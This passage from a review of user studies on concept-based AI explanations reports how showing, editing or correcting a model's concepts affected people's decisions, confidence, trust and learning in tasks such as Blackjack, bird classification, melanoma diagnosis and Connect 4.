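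Their second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played Blackjack with advice from a model. The model's concepts included the total value of the player's cards. Players made the best move more often when they saw the concepts than when they saw only the advice: 91.0% versus 84.6% with an accurate model, and 81.4% versus 78.1% with a less accurate one. With both models combined, the difference was barely significant (p = 0.042, one-sided test for improvement).

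Letting players edit the concepts did not significantly improve their decisions. With the accurate model, players who could edit the concepts chose the best move 83% to 87% of the time, less often than those who only saw them. Each group had 13 people, so the difference may be due to chance. Bogani and colleagues also point out that players had to adjust yes-or-no concepts with sliders, which may have confused them.

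These studies also tested whether correcting the concepts improves the label, as it usually did in Koh and colleagues' simulations. When people made the corrections, the concepts usually became more accurate, but the label improved consistently only for the less accurate Blackjack model. People often moved a slider to see what would happen and then moved it back. Furby and colleagues suspect that the models also relied on different concepts than people did.

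Researchers still rely on simulated corrections. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), which describes a bottleneck for cancer imaging, replaced only the wrong concept values with correct ones. The probability that the model ranked a random cancer above a random harmless case rose by 0.139 for lung nodules but by only 0.011 for masses. A radiologist would first have to find the wrong values, and the paper leaves tests with radiologists for future work.

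### Confidence and trust

In the first melanoma study, explanations hardly changed the clinicians' accuracy, but they increased the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the model by 18%, compared with seeing the model's diagnosis alone. The clinicians also agreed with the model more often, even when it was wrong. In those cases, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%. The increase was not statistically significant, but explanations should reduce agreement with wrong diagnoses.

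In the trial by Bogani and colleagues, concepts had less effect on confidence and trust. For emails, confidence did not differ among the groups. For birds, people with editable concepts were more confident than unaided people, but not significantly more confident than people who saw only the label. Overall trust was about the same with all three kinds of support.

The one exception was that people who had actually edited concepts agreed less than the label-only group with the statement "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user", for both emails and birds. They may have lost some trust after seeing the model get concepts wrong. But the model was right on 80% of the items and unaided people on 76% and 73%, so the statement was true of this model and these participants.

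### Learning from concept explanations

Explanations might also teach people to decide better by themselves. In *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023), people played three games of Connect 4, watched an expert program play, and then played three more games without help. Some read explanations of the program's moves, for example that a move "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row". Their scores improved more than those of people who saw no explanation, only the move, or a numerical comparison of the possible moves.

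In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft, the same kind of explanation did not help significantly more than no explanation. The program acts so often that its explanations were long and repetitive. They became helpful when Das and colleagues left out the less urgent concepts and grouped repeated steps.

These results concern teaching, and each group had only 15 people. The explanations came from a separate model that matched moves with concepts. They described what was good about a move, which may not be why the program chose it.

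### What happens when the concepts are wrong

No known trial has deliberately varied the accuracy of a bottleneck's concepts while keeping its labels the same. Furby and colleagues came close with two Blackjack models, but the less accurate model was worse at predicting both concepts and labels. Das and colleagues compared correct Connect 4 explanations with ones from a model that chose the wrong explanation 13.9% of the time, and players in both groups improved by similar amounts. With 15 people per group, the comparison could have missed a considerable difference.

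Bogani and colleagues looked for an effect in their existing data on birds, where the model got at most two of the six concepts wrong, and considered only the birds it had labelled correctly. As the number of wrong concepts increased, people with fixed concepts tended to reject the correct label more often, while people with editable concepts did not. The difference between these trends was significant (p = 0.042), but neither trend was significant by itself. People may forgive a mistake more easily if they can fix it, but this evidence is only suggestive.

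*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies that deliberately varied the correctness of other kinds of explanation. People classified birds, identified architectural styles or solved logic puzzles, and wrong explanations made their decisions worse in all three studies. But each study compared correct explanations with clearly wrong ones, whereas a bottleneck is more likely to get one or two concepts wrong in a list that otherwise looks sensible.

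In their own experiment, Baer and colleagues varied how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people line graphs in which highlighting marked the part that a simulated AI had supposedly used, and asked them to predict the AI's answer. The highlighting overlapped with the right part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted less accurately at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive.

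People's ratings of the explanations matched their success at predicting the AI's answers only when the highlighting was completely correct. If the same is true of concepts, asking users how well they understood a faulty concept list won't show whether it misled them.
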